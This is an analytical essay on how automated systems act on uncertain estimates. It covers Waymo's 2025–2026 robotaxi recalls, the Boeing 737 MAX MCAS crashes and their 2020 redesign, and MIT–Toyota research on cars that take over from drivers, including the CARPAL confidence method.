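On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

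According to Waymo's description, the software recognised the hazard, but the decision layer responded too weakly. Slowing down gains time, but this only helps if the car stops when it is still uncertain. Otherwise it still drives into the water, which may be deep enough to make it lose control. Waymo gives no reason for the weak response, but the designers may have worried that a car stopping on a fast road would be hit from behind.

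"Potentially untraversable" could mean that the software put the chance of deep water at 60%, or at 1%. If it was 60%, driving on was plainly the wrong decision. If it was 1% and the water was plainly deep, much of the fault lies with the estimate. The two faults need different repairs, and Waymo's report doesn't settle which one occurred. The company's interim measure is to keep cars away from roads and weather where flooding is likely, whichever fault occurred. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

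An earlier recall is a clearer example of bad priorities. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The software had recognised the bus and at first chosen the right response. In discussing the fault, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, so one rule may have overridden another.

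Waymo's remedy does not seem to have solved the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five more violations after an update in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

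### Closed freeway lanes

Cars that drove into freeway construction zones led to a recall in June 2026 and another in November. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the earlier events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs because the software did not recognise them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo gives both explanations for these seven without saying which applies to which car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger told CBS San Francisco his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights on a trip in May, but his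 account does not show what the software had recognised.

The difference matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other. Suppose braking is a loss of 5 and the software treats driving into a construction zone as a loss of only 2. If it is 90% sure there is a zone ahead, driving on has an expected loss of 1.8, so the car doesn't brake. Perfect recognition would raise the expected loss only to 2, and the car still wouldn't brake. Now suppose the software correctly treats entering the zone as a loss of 1,000 but puts the chance of a zone at 0.001. The expected loss is 1, so the car again drives on, this time because of the estimate. Raising the loss to 2,000 still wouldn't make it brake.

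Waymo's remedy included new software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected that the car "may be" in a construction zone. This uses uncertainty directly, because the car no longer needs a confirmed detection before it responds, although Waymo does not say how likely a construction zone must be. The company also changed its operations so that cars would enter planned construction zones less often and remote staff could help more when one did. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

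The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, based on the recall documents. Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered them on 9 November. The resulting recall, number 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

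The published accounts do not make clear whether these were failures of recognition, priorities or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests both. The article attributes the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links to the recall report.

The day after the three entries, another Waymo car tried to get past police conducting a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in this manoeuvre a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car may have recognised only a slow vehicle ahead and tried to overtake it, but Waymo has not said whether this happened.

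California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy. The June changes were not enough to prevent the new incidents, but they may have had some effect. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars met and avoided.

### Crash rates and rare failures

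A list of failures like this one gives little indication of how often robotaxis crash. By the time of the June recall, Waymo reported more than 170 million miles of automated driving and claimed a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in crashes causing serious injury or worse compared with human drivers, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. BGR cites earlier company figures of 80% fewer crashes causing any injury and 91% fewer causing serious injury. Rivers cites a later claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

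All of these figures come from Waymo and depend on which human drivers and roads the company chose for comparison. Even if they somewhat overstate the safety of Waymo's cars, they make it hard to argue from a handful of recalls that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

The number of vehicles in a recall is not a failure rate either. Waymo reported that 100% of 444 vehicles had the towed-pickup defect because all of them ran the same software, but only two had hit anything because of it. In 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, so the 13 entries into construction zones between 11 April and 18 May were a tiny share of its trips. But most of those trips may never have gone near a closed freeway lane. The failure rate would be about 1.3% if the fleet encountered 1,000 closed lanes in that period, and about 0.013% if it encountered 100,000. Waymo's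 recall report does not give the number.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. An empty car that drives between cones at speed and hits nobody adds miles to the record but no crash. The 11 autumn incidents therefore could not have worsened Waymo's crash rate, even though they put construction workers at risk.

Cruise is the only company in these reports to estimate how often a fault would recur. It reviewed past driving data, ran simulations and concluded that its collision software could lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time of the bus collision seven months earlier, its cars had driven just over one million driverless miles, far too few to reveal a fault that rare. Over the 170 million miles that Waymo later reported, an equally frequent fault would be expected to cause about 2 to 17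 such crashes.

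## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that overrode pilots on one faulty sensor

Unlike a driverless robotaxi, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner has two pilots on board who can correct a wrong estimate, but on two flights they could not overcome its automation. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated flight control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

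MCAS acted on an estimate of the angle at which the wing was meeting the air, and it treated a high value as a danger. This was an estimate of the aircraft's present state, not a forecast. In the terms used for cars, the sensor and its electronics were the predictor and MCAS was the decision layer. This was a form of shared control, because MCAS acted while the pilots were flying by hand.

### How MCAS worked

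A wing's angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. A vane on each side of the 737's fuselage measures this angle.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA, 2020) explains that near a stall or in a tight turn, these engines made the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so a pilot who kept pulling back had to pull harder. This change in feel was its certified purpose, although Euronews (2019) called it an anti-stall system. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety board's account of the Lion Air crash, adds that Boeing also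 used MCAS because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the earlier model that pilots could switch without simulator training.

The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Flaps are the wing panels that an aircraft extends for takeoff and landing.
2. One of two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight, using only the vane on its own side. The left computer was in charge after the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.
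3. When that vane's reading passed a threshold, which depended on airspeed, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
4. When the reading fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which also moves the stabiliser. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again if the reading was still high. The new movement started from wherever the stabiliser now was.

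The last step assumed that pilots would use the switch to fully rebalance the aircraft. With a vane stuck at a high reading, each correction led to another nose-down command. The pilot's repeated nose-up trim was also evidence that the first command was a mistake, but MCAS did not use that evidence.

Boeing had also weakened the pilots' most natural response, which was to pull back on the column. On earlier 737s, this stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still stop MCAS permanently with two cutout switches on the centre console, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

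### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft's left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. At one point the readings were 18 and −3 degrees. An engineer had installed the left sensor the day before, and an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. The FAA calls its output "valid erroneous" data. The computer received a confident error, a wrong number marked as valid, because the electronics could detect a broken circuit but not a miscalibrated vane, which produces a clean signal.

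As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column to warn of a stall. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. Two minutes later the flaps were fully retracted, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for the flaps to be extended, which prevented MCAS from acting. According to KNKT, the flaps were retracted again about two and a half minutes later with no recorded discussion, and MCAS began repeatedly trimming the nose down while the pilots trimmed it back up.

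For more than five minutes, the captain corrected most of the nose-down movements. He generally restored the stabiliser to above 5 units, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and one unit is one degree. He then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows the last minute of the recording.

| Seconds before the end | Stabiliser commands | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 units |
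| 46 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | MCAS, down for 3 seconds, then first officer, up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 35 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | MCAS, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |
| 8 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | Near 0 |
| 1 | MCAS, down until the recording ended | Near 0 |

MCAS commanded nose-down movement for about 24 seconds in that minute, and the first officer commanded nose-up movement for about 10. His switch also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Four seconds on the switch gained 0.5 units, and the next eight seconds of MCAS took away 2.1. He also pulled on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds (about 29 to 42 kilograms), but the elevators, the smaller surfaces that the column controls, could no longer overcome the stabiliser. The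 aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

Between the final retraction of the flaps and the crash, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. The pilots could recover from any single command, but to keep control they had to correct each one almost completely. The captain seems to have handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning this. The published transcript includes his request for the first officer to take over but nothing about the trim.

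### The flight before, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. They later reconnected it, disconnected it again when the nose-down commands returned, and trimmed by hand until they landed.

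After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what was happening and deal with it. On 7 November 2018, four months before Flight 302 crashed, the agency ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser as an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software.

Ethiopia's transport minister said that nothing was wrong with flight 302 before takeoff, but that the left sensor failed immediately afterwards and sent faulty data to the flight control system, according to the Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022). AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the official probable cause, which begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS". The FAA says flight recorder data show that the crews in both accidents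 could not manage the stabiliser's movement together with the other effects of the sensor failure. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) places the crash 28 nautical miles (52 kilometres) southeast of Addis Ababa airport.

A miscalibrated vane and a vane that fails after takeoff are different faults, and a remedy for one might not prevent the other. On both flights, however, the decision layer accepted the false reading and kept acting on it.

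### Evidence that did not reach MCAS or the pilots

On flight 610, the right-hand vane was enough to show that something was wrong, and the aircraft's speed was further evidence. A little over two minutes into the flight, the two pilots' airspeed indicators read 306 and 318 knots, far above the speeds at which an airliner in roughly level flight stalls. The false angle also fed the captain's display, which therefore showed a minimum safe speed of about 285 knots. The first officer's display, which used the right vane, showed no such limit.

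Boeing had specified a comparison of the two vanes, but only to alert the pilots. The alert, AOA DISAGREE (AOA stands for angle of attack), was meant to be standard on every MAX, but the delivered software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional display. About 20% of airlines had bought it, according to KNKT, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

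A working alert would have shown the crew that a sensor was wrong, but not that MCAS was moving the stabiliser because of it. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The trim wheels beside the pilots' seats visibly turn whenever the stabiliser moves, but an older speed-control function also turns them often during takeoff and climb. The messages the crew of flight 610 received concerned speed and altitude. While the captain countered the trim, the first officer was reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the crew never identified a runaway stabiliser. Boeing later reworded the runaway-stabiliser checklist to cover any movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, as well as continuous movement.

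### The 2020 redesign

The FAA approved Boeing's redesign on 18 November 2020. Each of the main changes answers a particular fault.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One false reading could trigger MCAS | The computers compare both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| A pilot's correction reset MCAS, which then acted again | MCAS acts once per high-angle event. The measured angle must fall well below the threshold before it can act again |
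| Repeated movements added up | MCAS switches off once the stabiliser is a set distance from its position at the first activation. The pilots can then still hold level flight with the column alone |
| Most aircraft lacked a working AOA DISAGREE alert, and pilots knew nothing about MCAS | The alert works on every aircraft, a SPEED TRIM FAIL light shows that MCAS is off, and pilots train on MCAS |
| A miscalibrated sensor got through repair and installation | The repair manual adds an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors before each aircraft flew again |

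Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the tolerances of the sensors and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A smaller threshold would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a larger one would let bigger errors through. The 21-degree error on flight 610 was almost four times the threshold, so the new software would have switched MCAS off. Systems that take over from a car's driver also need a threshold, and choosing it involves a similar compromise.

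For smaller disagreements, the computer uses a second filter, which outputs the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous output. If the readings are 3 and 8 degrees and the previous output was 0, the new output is 3. If both readings then rise by 7 degrees, to 10 and 15, the output becomes 10. The output therefore follows the lower reading while the angle is rising, so a vane that reads slightly too high can't trigger MCAS early. It follows the higher reading while the angle is falling. The FAA gives a different reason for the filter, which is to suppress an oscillating signal.

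The limits on activation matter if the comparison fails. The first nose-down movement on flight 610 shifted the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the captain recovered. Under the new rules, a constantly high reading would not trigger a second movement. If the reading fell and rose again, MCAS could act again, but the limit on total movement would still leave the pilots in control. The FAA does not expect that limit ever to be needed.

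Boeing says these changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air flight "from ever happening again". The FAA based its support for the redesign on about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and its analysis of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. These tests are good evidence about the faults the testers introduced, but weaker evidence about faults nobody thought of.

### What two sensors cannot settle

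When one vane reads 18 degrees and the other −3, at least one is wrong, but the two readings alone aren't enough to tell which. The redesigned software switches MCAS off instead of choosing between the readings, and leaves the flying to the pilots.

Switching MCAS off does little harm because the aircraft does not need it to fly, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. The pilots lose the heavier column feel in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make. Leaving it on when the sensor data may be wrong risks another crash, so even a small doubt about the data justifies switching it off. A self-driving car on a freeway has no equally harmless option, because if it loses its only estimate of the traffic ahead, it must either stop or keep driving without one.

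A faulty vane also distorts speed and altitude readings, so the pilots still need other sources to decide which instruments to trust. The checklist that the Lion Air first officer was reading called for comparing the captain's, first officer's and standby airspeed indicators, and it listed ground speed and engine power among the readings that remained reliable. Software could make a similar comparison using a third vane, or an angle of attack calculated from speed and other measurements, and disregard a source that disagreed with the other two.

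Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if they can fail together. Suppose each vane gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If the faults are independent, both vanes give false readings on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. If a tenth of the faults have a cause that affects both vanes, such as the same mistake in two repairs, this happens about once in a million flights, or 10,000 times as often. The readings would also have to be wrong by similar amounts to pass the 5.5-degree check. Waymo's two collisions with the towed pickup involved the same problem because the cars shared software.

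If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor vane, the redesigned MCAS still operates using the other alone. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because any false activation would be limited to a single command.

### The dispute over causes

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to the summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT found that Boeing was the catalyst, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

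The case against the design rests largely on how Boeing assessed it. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so its process did not require a detailed analysis of what could cause one. Boeing tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, the most MCAS could command at high speed, but never the low-speed maximum of 2.5 degrees. It also did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would have set off the stick shaker and the other warnings. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would counter each one with trim.

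Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, during which MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees. The captain of flight 610 pulled on the column within two seconds, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switch. KNKT found the delay understandable, since pilots react to the force they feel on the column and at first had no reason to think of the trim.

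Maintenance also failed to catch the sensor's error. The engineer who installed the sensor lacked the recommended test equipment and used an approved alternative, but did not record the values. The photographs he gave investigators as proof of a successful test showed another aircraft. Boeing and the NTSB later found that the alternative test detected a 33-degree error in a sensor, and KNKT concluded that it would also have detected a 21-degree error. The crew of the flight before the accident reported the speed and altitude problems but did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches.

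The crew had weaknesses too. The first officer took about a minute to find the airspeed checklist, and his training records mention trouble with manual flying and stall recovery. The previous crew had shown that the aircraft could be saved.

Investigators disagreed about Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Ethiopia's final report treats the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. It argued that the investigation had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings. France's investigators, whose help Ethiopia had requested, also questioned the findings and suggested changes, Key.Aero reports.

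The American and French criticism is fair, because a report that names a single cause and contains little about the crew cannot show what better training or clearer warnings would have changed. But the criticism does not clear the design. MCAS acted on a false reading on three known flights, and only one crew saved the aircraft, which is a poor record for a safeguard that depended on pilots responding correctly. After the first crash, the FAA relied on a revised procedure for pilots, but by 2020 it required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

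## Taking over from a driver: the MIT and Toyota experiments

MCAS pushed the nose down without estimating what the pilots were trying to do. A car that takes over from its driver can make a similar mistake by overriding someone who was about to brake anyway. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Toyota Research Institute developed several parallel-autonomy systems, which differ mainly in how they account for what the driver will do next. The researchers tested these systems in simulation, on recorded drives and on model cars, so none of the results come from a car taking over from its driver in real traffic.

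### A controller that stays close to the driver's input

The controller that Schwarting and colleagues built reads the driver's steering angle and acceleration ten times a second. Each time, it plans the next nine seconds, carries out the first command of the plan and starts again. Among the plans that keep the car on the road and clear of other road users, it looks for one that stays close to what the driver is doing. In symbols, it picks the steering and acceleration commands that minimise

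Σ [ β · ω(t) · Jₕ + (1 − ω(t)) · Jₜ ] · Δt

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, each lasting Δt. The penalty for intervening is Jₕ = (a − aₕ)² + 2(δ − δₕ)², where aₕ and δₕ are the driver's acceleration and steering angle, and a and δ are the plan's. Jₜ is the penalty for the plan itself, which rises with harsh control inputs and distance from the middle of the lane and falls with progress along the road. The weights β and ω(t) set the balance between the two penalties.

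Every plan must also obey the car's physics and keep the car between the road edges and outside an ellipse around every other road user. Because these are constraints, the planner cannot accept a predicted collision in order to stay closer to the driver's input. The ellipses grow as the prediction of the other vehicle becomes less certain. In one simulated example, a plan that ignored this uncertainty had the car merge in front of another vehicle, while a plan that allowed for it kept the car back.

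The size of the ellipse depends on a limit that Schwarting and colleagues describe as the accepted probability of collision. Their formula, however, draws the edge where the probability density of the other vehicle's position falls to that limit, and the density at the centre drops as the position becomes more uncertain. With a limit of 0.01 per square metre and the same spread in every direction, the formula adds a margin of about 2.4 metres for a spread of 1 metre, 3.3 metres for a spread of 2, and 3.2 metres for a spread of 3. At a spread of 4 metres the margin disappears, so a very uncertain prediction would get no extra margin. The controller caps the growth of the uncertainty, at least sideways, which may keep it out of this range, depending on the values chosen.

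### Why the controller needs a prediction of the driver

To compare a whole plan with the driver's wishes, the controller would need the steering and acceleration the driver will want several seconds from now, but it can measure only the present ones. In *Safe nonlinear trajectory generation for parallel autonomy with a dynamic vehicle model*, an extended version of the work, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) therefore hold the driver's present input constant and let its weight fall quickly. The weighting factor ω(t) starts at 1 and drops to 0.1 after half a second. With β set to 500, the weight on the driver's input falls below the weight on the plan's own cost after about 1.35 seconds. From then on, the plan mostly follows the lane, regardless of what the driver wants.

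This amounts to a forecast of the driver with no uncertainty. It usually does little harm, because the controller carries out only the first command of each plan, where the driver's input still dominates. It matters more when a driver is late to brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary queue. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would take 37.5 metres, and braking at 7 would take 16. When the queue is between 16 and 37.5 metres away, an attentive driver who likes to brake late and a driver who is looking at a phone may give the same input. A controller that uses only the present input has to treat them alike. It can wait for both and brake hard at the end, or brake early for both and annoy the attentive one. Schwarting and colleagues make this choice less stark by making small corrections before the car reaches its limits, partly to avoid startling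 the driver.

The system performed well under these assumptions. In the extended version, a person using a steering wheel and pedals drove through 100 randomly generated scenarios with a left turn across traffic. The car never crashed, although the researchers deliberately gave it inputs that would otherwise have caused collisions. A system that crashed in 3% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a crash. The controller departed from the driver's input by an average of 23% of the maximum possible amount with an aggressive driver and 3% with a calm one.

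The controller guarantees safety only if its optimisation solver finds a solution and it has good enough information about the road, the obstacles and the likely motion of other traffic. Schwarting and colleagues acknowledge that the solver may not find a solution, because a plan that is safe now does not ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next step. In simulation, they could supply the information about the surroundings that the controller needed. The controller would not detect an Uber-style error, in which the software predicts that a walking person will stand still.

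### Two predictors and an estimate of their errors

Two years later, Huang and colleagues built the kind of driver forecast the controller lacked. Their system has two predictors. One is a neural network that uses camera images, the steering angle, the accelerator position and the car's recent motion. It outputs a mixture model, a set of weighted bell curves, so it can give separate probabilities to turning left and going straight. The other assumes that the car will keep its current speed and rate of turn.

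The second network, introduced in the first section, estimates each predictor's error separately. The system then uses the predictor with the smaller estimated error and can issue a warning if neither seems reliable.

The data came from 14 trips, 30 hours in total, in a Lexus in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Ann Arbor and Los Altos. The researchers concentrated on driving near intersections. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead.

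| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.01 m |
| Constant speed and rate of turn | 3.11 m |
| The one with the smaller estimated error | 2.33 m |
| The better one every time, chosen with hindsight | 2.17 m |

On its own, the neural network was barely better than the simple rule. Most of the improvement came from choosing between the two. The simple rule did better in smooth driving, and the network did better when the car was braking, accelerating or turning sharply. Choosing by the error estimates gave the better predictor only 75% of the time, but a wrong choice added only about 0.64 metres of error on average, so the two predictors must have been similarly accurate in many of those cases.

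A system that may take over from the driver must also detect when both predictors are wrong. Huang and colleagues called a sample uncertain if both predictors were off by more than 2.54 metres, the average error in a set of difficult cases they had picked by hand. About 40% of the test samples were uncertain, and the second network flagged 82% of them. It correctly classified 94% of the remaining samples as having a small error. For 1,000 samples, these percentages give the following counts.

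| | Estimated error large | Estimated error small |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictors miss by more than 2.54 m | 328 | 72 |
| At least one predictor is closer | 36 | 564 |

About 7% of all samples were therefore badly predicted without any warning. The right-hand column matters more for a decision layer. It contains 636 samples where the forecast seems reliable enough to act on, but 72 of those forecasts are wrong, so a layer that took over only in such cases would be using a bad forecast about 11% of the time.

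These percentages are shares of moments rather than intersections, so they can't be converted into a rate of wrong interventions. The same drives yielded about 600,000 samples in 30 hours, or between five and six per second, so one misjudged turn can produce a run of bad samples. The next forecast may also correct the last one before the car acts.

The forecasts were more reliable over short distances. The share of uncertain samples began to climb quickly only for predictions more than 1.4 seconds ahead. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 21 metres in that time and needs 16 metres for a hard stop. A short forecast may therefore be enough for a last-moment emergency stop, but gentle braking would have to begin earlier, while the forecast is still poor.

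### CARPAL: confidence for a particular decision

An error in metres is also a poor measure of danger. Stopping 3 metres further along an empty lane than the system predicted is harmless, but passing 1 metre closer to a row of parked cars than predicted may cause a collision. In *CARPAL*, Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring task-specific confidence, meaning confidence in how good or bad a forecast's consequences are for the decision at hand.

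CARPAL gives each position on a possible path a utility, which is a score for how desirable it is:

r = sigmoid(d²) + 0.1 · log P

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sigmoid function turns d² into a score that, with distances in metres, is 0.5 at contact, 0.73 at 1 metre and 0.98 at 2 metres, so extra distance beyond that adds little to the score. P is the likelihood that the driver intends to pass through that position, which CARPAL estimates from its own predicted paths. The utility of a whole path is the average over its positions.

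To train the system, the researchers sampled 10 possible driver paths for each scene and calculated the mean and variance of their utilities, μₕ and σₕ². They did the same for 10 paths from a backup planner, which gave μₚ and σₚ². The backup planner looks for a safe route that stays close to the driver's intention. Its 10 paths differ because the researchers randomly added and removed obstacles and sometimes shifted the goal to imitate a real system's perception errors.

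Calculating these four numbers takes about half a second, which is too slow for a moving car. CARPAL therefore trains a neural network to estimate them from the camera image and the vehicle's state. Each estimate takes about 9 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor. CARPAL then applies this rule, where η is a fixed threshold.

| Mean utilities | Variances | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Driver at least as good as backup (μₕ ≥ μₚ) | Any | Do nothing |
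| Driver worse than backup (μₕ < μₚ) | Both below η | Take over and follow the backup plan |
| Driver worse than backup (μₕ < μₚ) | At least one not below η | Warn the driver |

The rule allows the system to act even when the driver's exact path is very uncertain. The predicted paths in a scene may end several metres apart, but if they all pass too close to the same parked car, their utilities are all low and the variance of those utilities is small. This forecast would count as unreliable under the 2019 error estimate, although the paths differ little in utility, which is all that matters for the decision.

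### The test with artificial dangers

CARPAL used the same 30 hours of driving, but a trained safety driver drove the car, so the recordings contained no dangerous situations. The researchers created some by altering 10% of the test set. In some samples they stretched the car's past and future path by 20%, which occasionally made the car hit an obstacle. In others they added an object to the camera image, coloured much like a building wall, to imitate a pedestrian or cyclist suddenly appearing.

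The researchers compared CARPAL with two other rules. The first took over if the car would come within 1.6 metres of an obstacle by keeping its present velocity. The second applied the same distance test to the neural network's forecast, but took over only if the forecast's estimated accuracy was high enough.

The rule based on accuracy did worse than the constant-velocity rule, which had no measure of uncertainty. In many of the dangerous samples, the forecast's estimated accuracy was low, so the accuracy-based rule left the driver in control. CARPAL did better than both. At a given rate of false alarms, it caught more of the cases that needed an intervention than the accuracy-based rule did. It also caused fewer false alarms than the constant-velocity rule, which did not account for the possibility that a driver might slow down before reaching an obstacle.

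The accuracy rule failed because it left the driver in control when the prediction was uncertain, and in these samples the driver was about to crash. Leaving the driver in control is the obvious fallback in parallel autonomy, whereas for the driverless car beside the cyclist, uncertainty was a reason to brake. A driver heading for a wall is also unusual, so a predictor trained on ordinary driving is likely to be least certain when the driver most needs help.

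The size of CARPAL's advantage is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues report that the system improved utility by 35.6% on average in risky scenarios, which doesn't mean that it reduced collisions by 35.6%. The percentage also depends on where zero is on the utility scale, which has no natural zero. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.678 is an improvement of 35.6%, but if every score were higher by 1, the same change would be an improvement of about 12%.

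The definition of a correct intervention also favoured CARPAL. An intervention counted as necessary only if the driver would come within 1.6 metres of an obstacle and the backup plan had a higher utility than the driver's path. The second condition is sensible, since there is no point in taking over with a worse plan, but it means that the researchers scored all three rules using the utility function that CARPAL had learned to estimate, which the other two rules did not use.

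The added obstacles also make the drivers seem unusually inattentive, because the drivers could not react to objects that were added to the recording afterwards. A driver facing a real obstacle would often have seen it and begun to brake, and a system that took over then might have interfered with someone who was already dealing with the danger.

Later work on evaluating predictors still uses the ordinary distance error alongside other measures. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes choosing the evaluation to suit the scene, and includes distance error because it is often good enough where road users interact little, as on highways. Its general formula averages the error over all the predicted paths. At the T-junction from the first section, where drivers turn to +10 or −10 metres, a predictor that gives both turns has one exact path and one that is 20 metres off, for an average error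 of 10. A predictor that sends every car straight into the wall at 0 also has an average error of 10, so the average doesn't distinguish the two. The formula also allows counting only the closest path, which would give an error of 0 for the first predictor and 10 for the second.

### When more danger leads to less action

CARPAL's variance threshold can prevent it from taking over when a crash is likely. Suppose a driver will either brake in time, with a utility of 0.9, or hit a parked car, with a utility of 0.5. The backup plan has a utility of 0.85 and almost no variance, and the threshold η is 0.02. If the chance of a crash is *p*, the driver's mean utility is 0.9 − 0.4*p* and the variance is 0.16*p*(1 − *p*).

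| Chance of a crash | Driver's mean utility | Variance | CARPAL's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.014 | Do nothing |
| 14% | 0.844 | 0.019 | Take over |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.040 | Warn |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.014 | Take over |

With these invented numbers, CARPAL takes over at a 14% risk of a crash but only warns at 50%, and it does not take over again until the risk passes 85%. Variance is greatest when a crash and a safe outcome are equally likely, so the rule treats a 50% risk as its least reliable forecast. On the scale from the cyclist example, driving on at a 50% risk would have an expected loss of 500, compared with 5 for braking. A threshold above 0.04 would remove the problem here, but then the driver's variance would never affect the decision.

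Huang and colleagues added the threshold to prevent the system from taking over when there is a considerable chance that the driver would do better. They also argue that people forgive human mistakes more readily than those of an automated system. That is a good reason to be careful about the backup planner's variance, since an unreliable backup plan may itself cause a crash. The driver's variance, however, can come from aleatoric uncertainty about whether the driver will brake, in which case the risk is real, or from epistemic uncertainty about an unfamiliar scene, and a single variance doesn't separate the two. One of the paper's examples of a justified warning is a scene with construction cones, which were new to the system.

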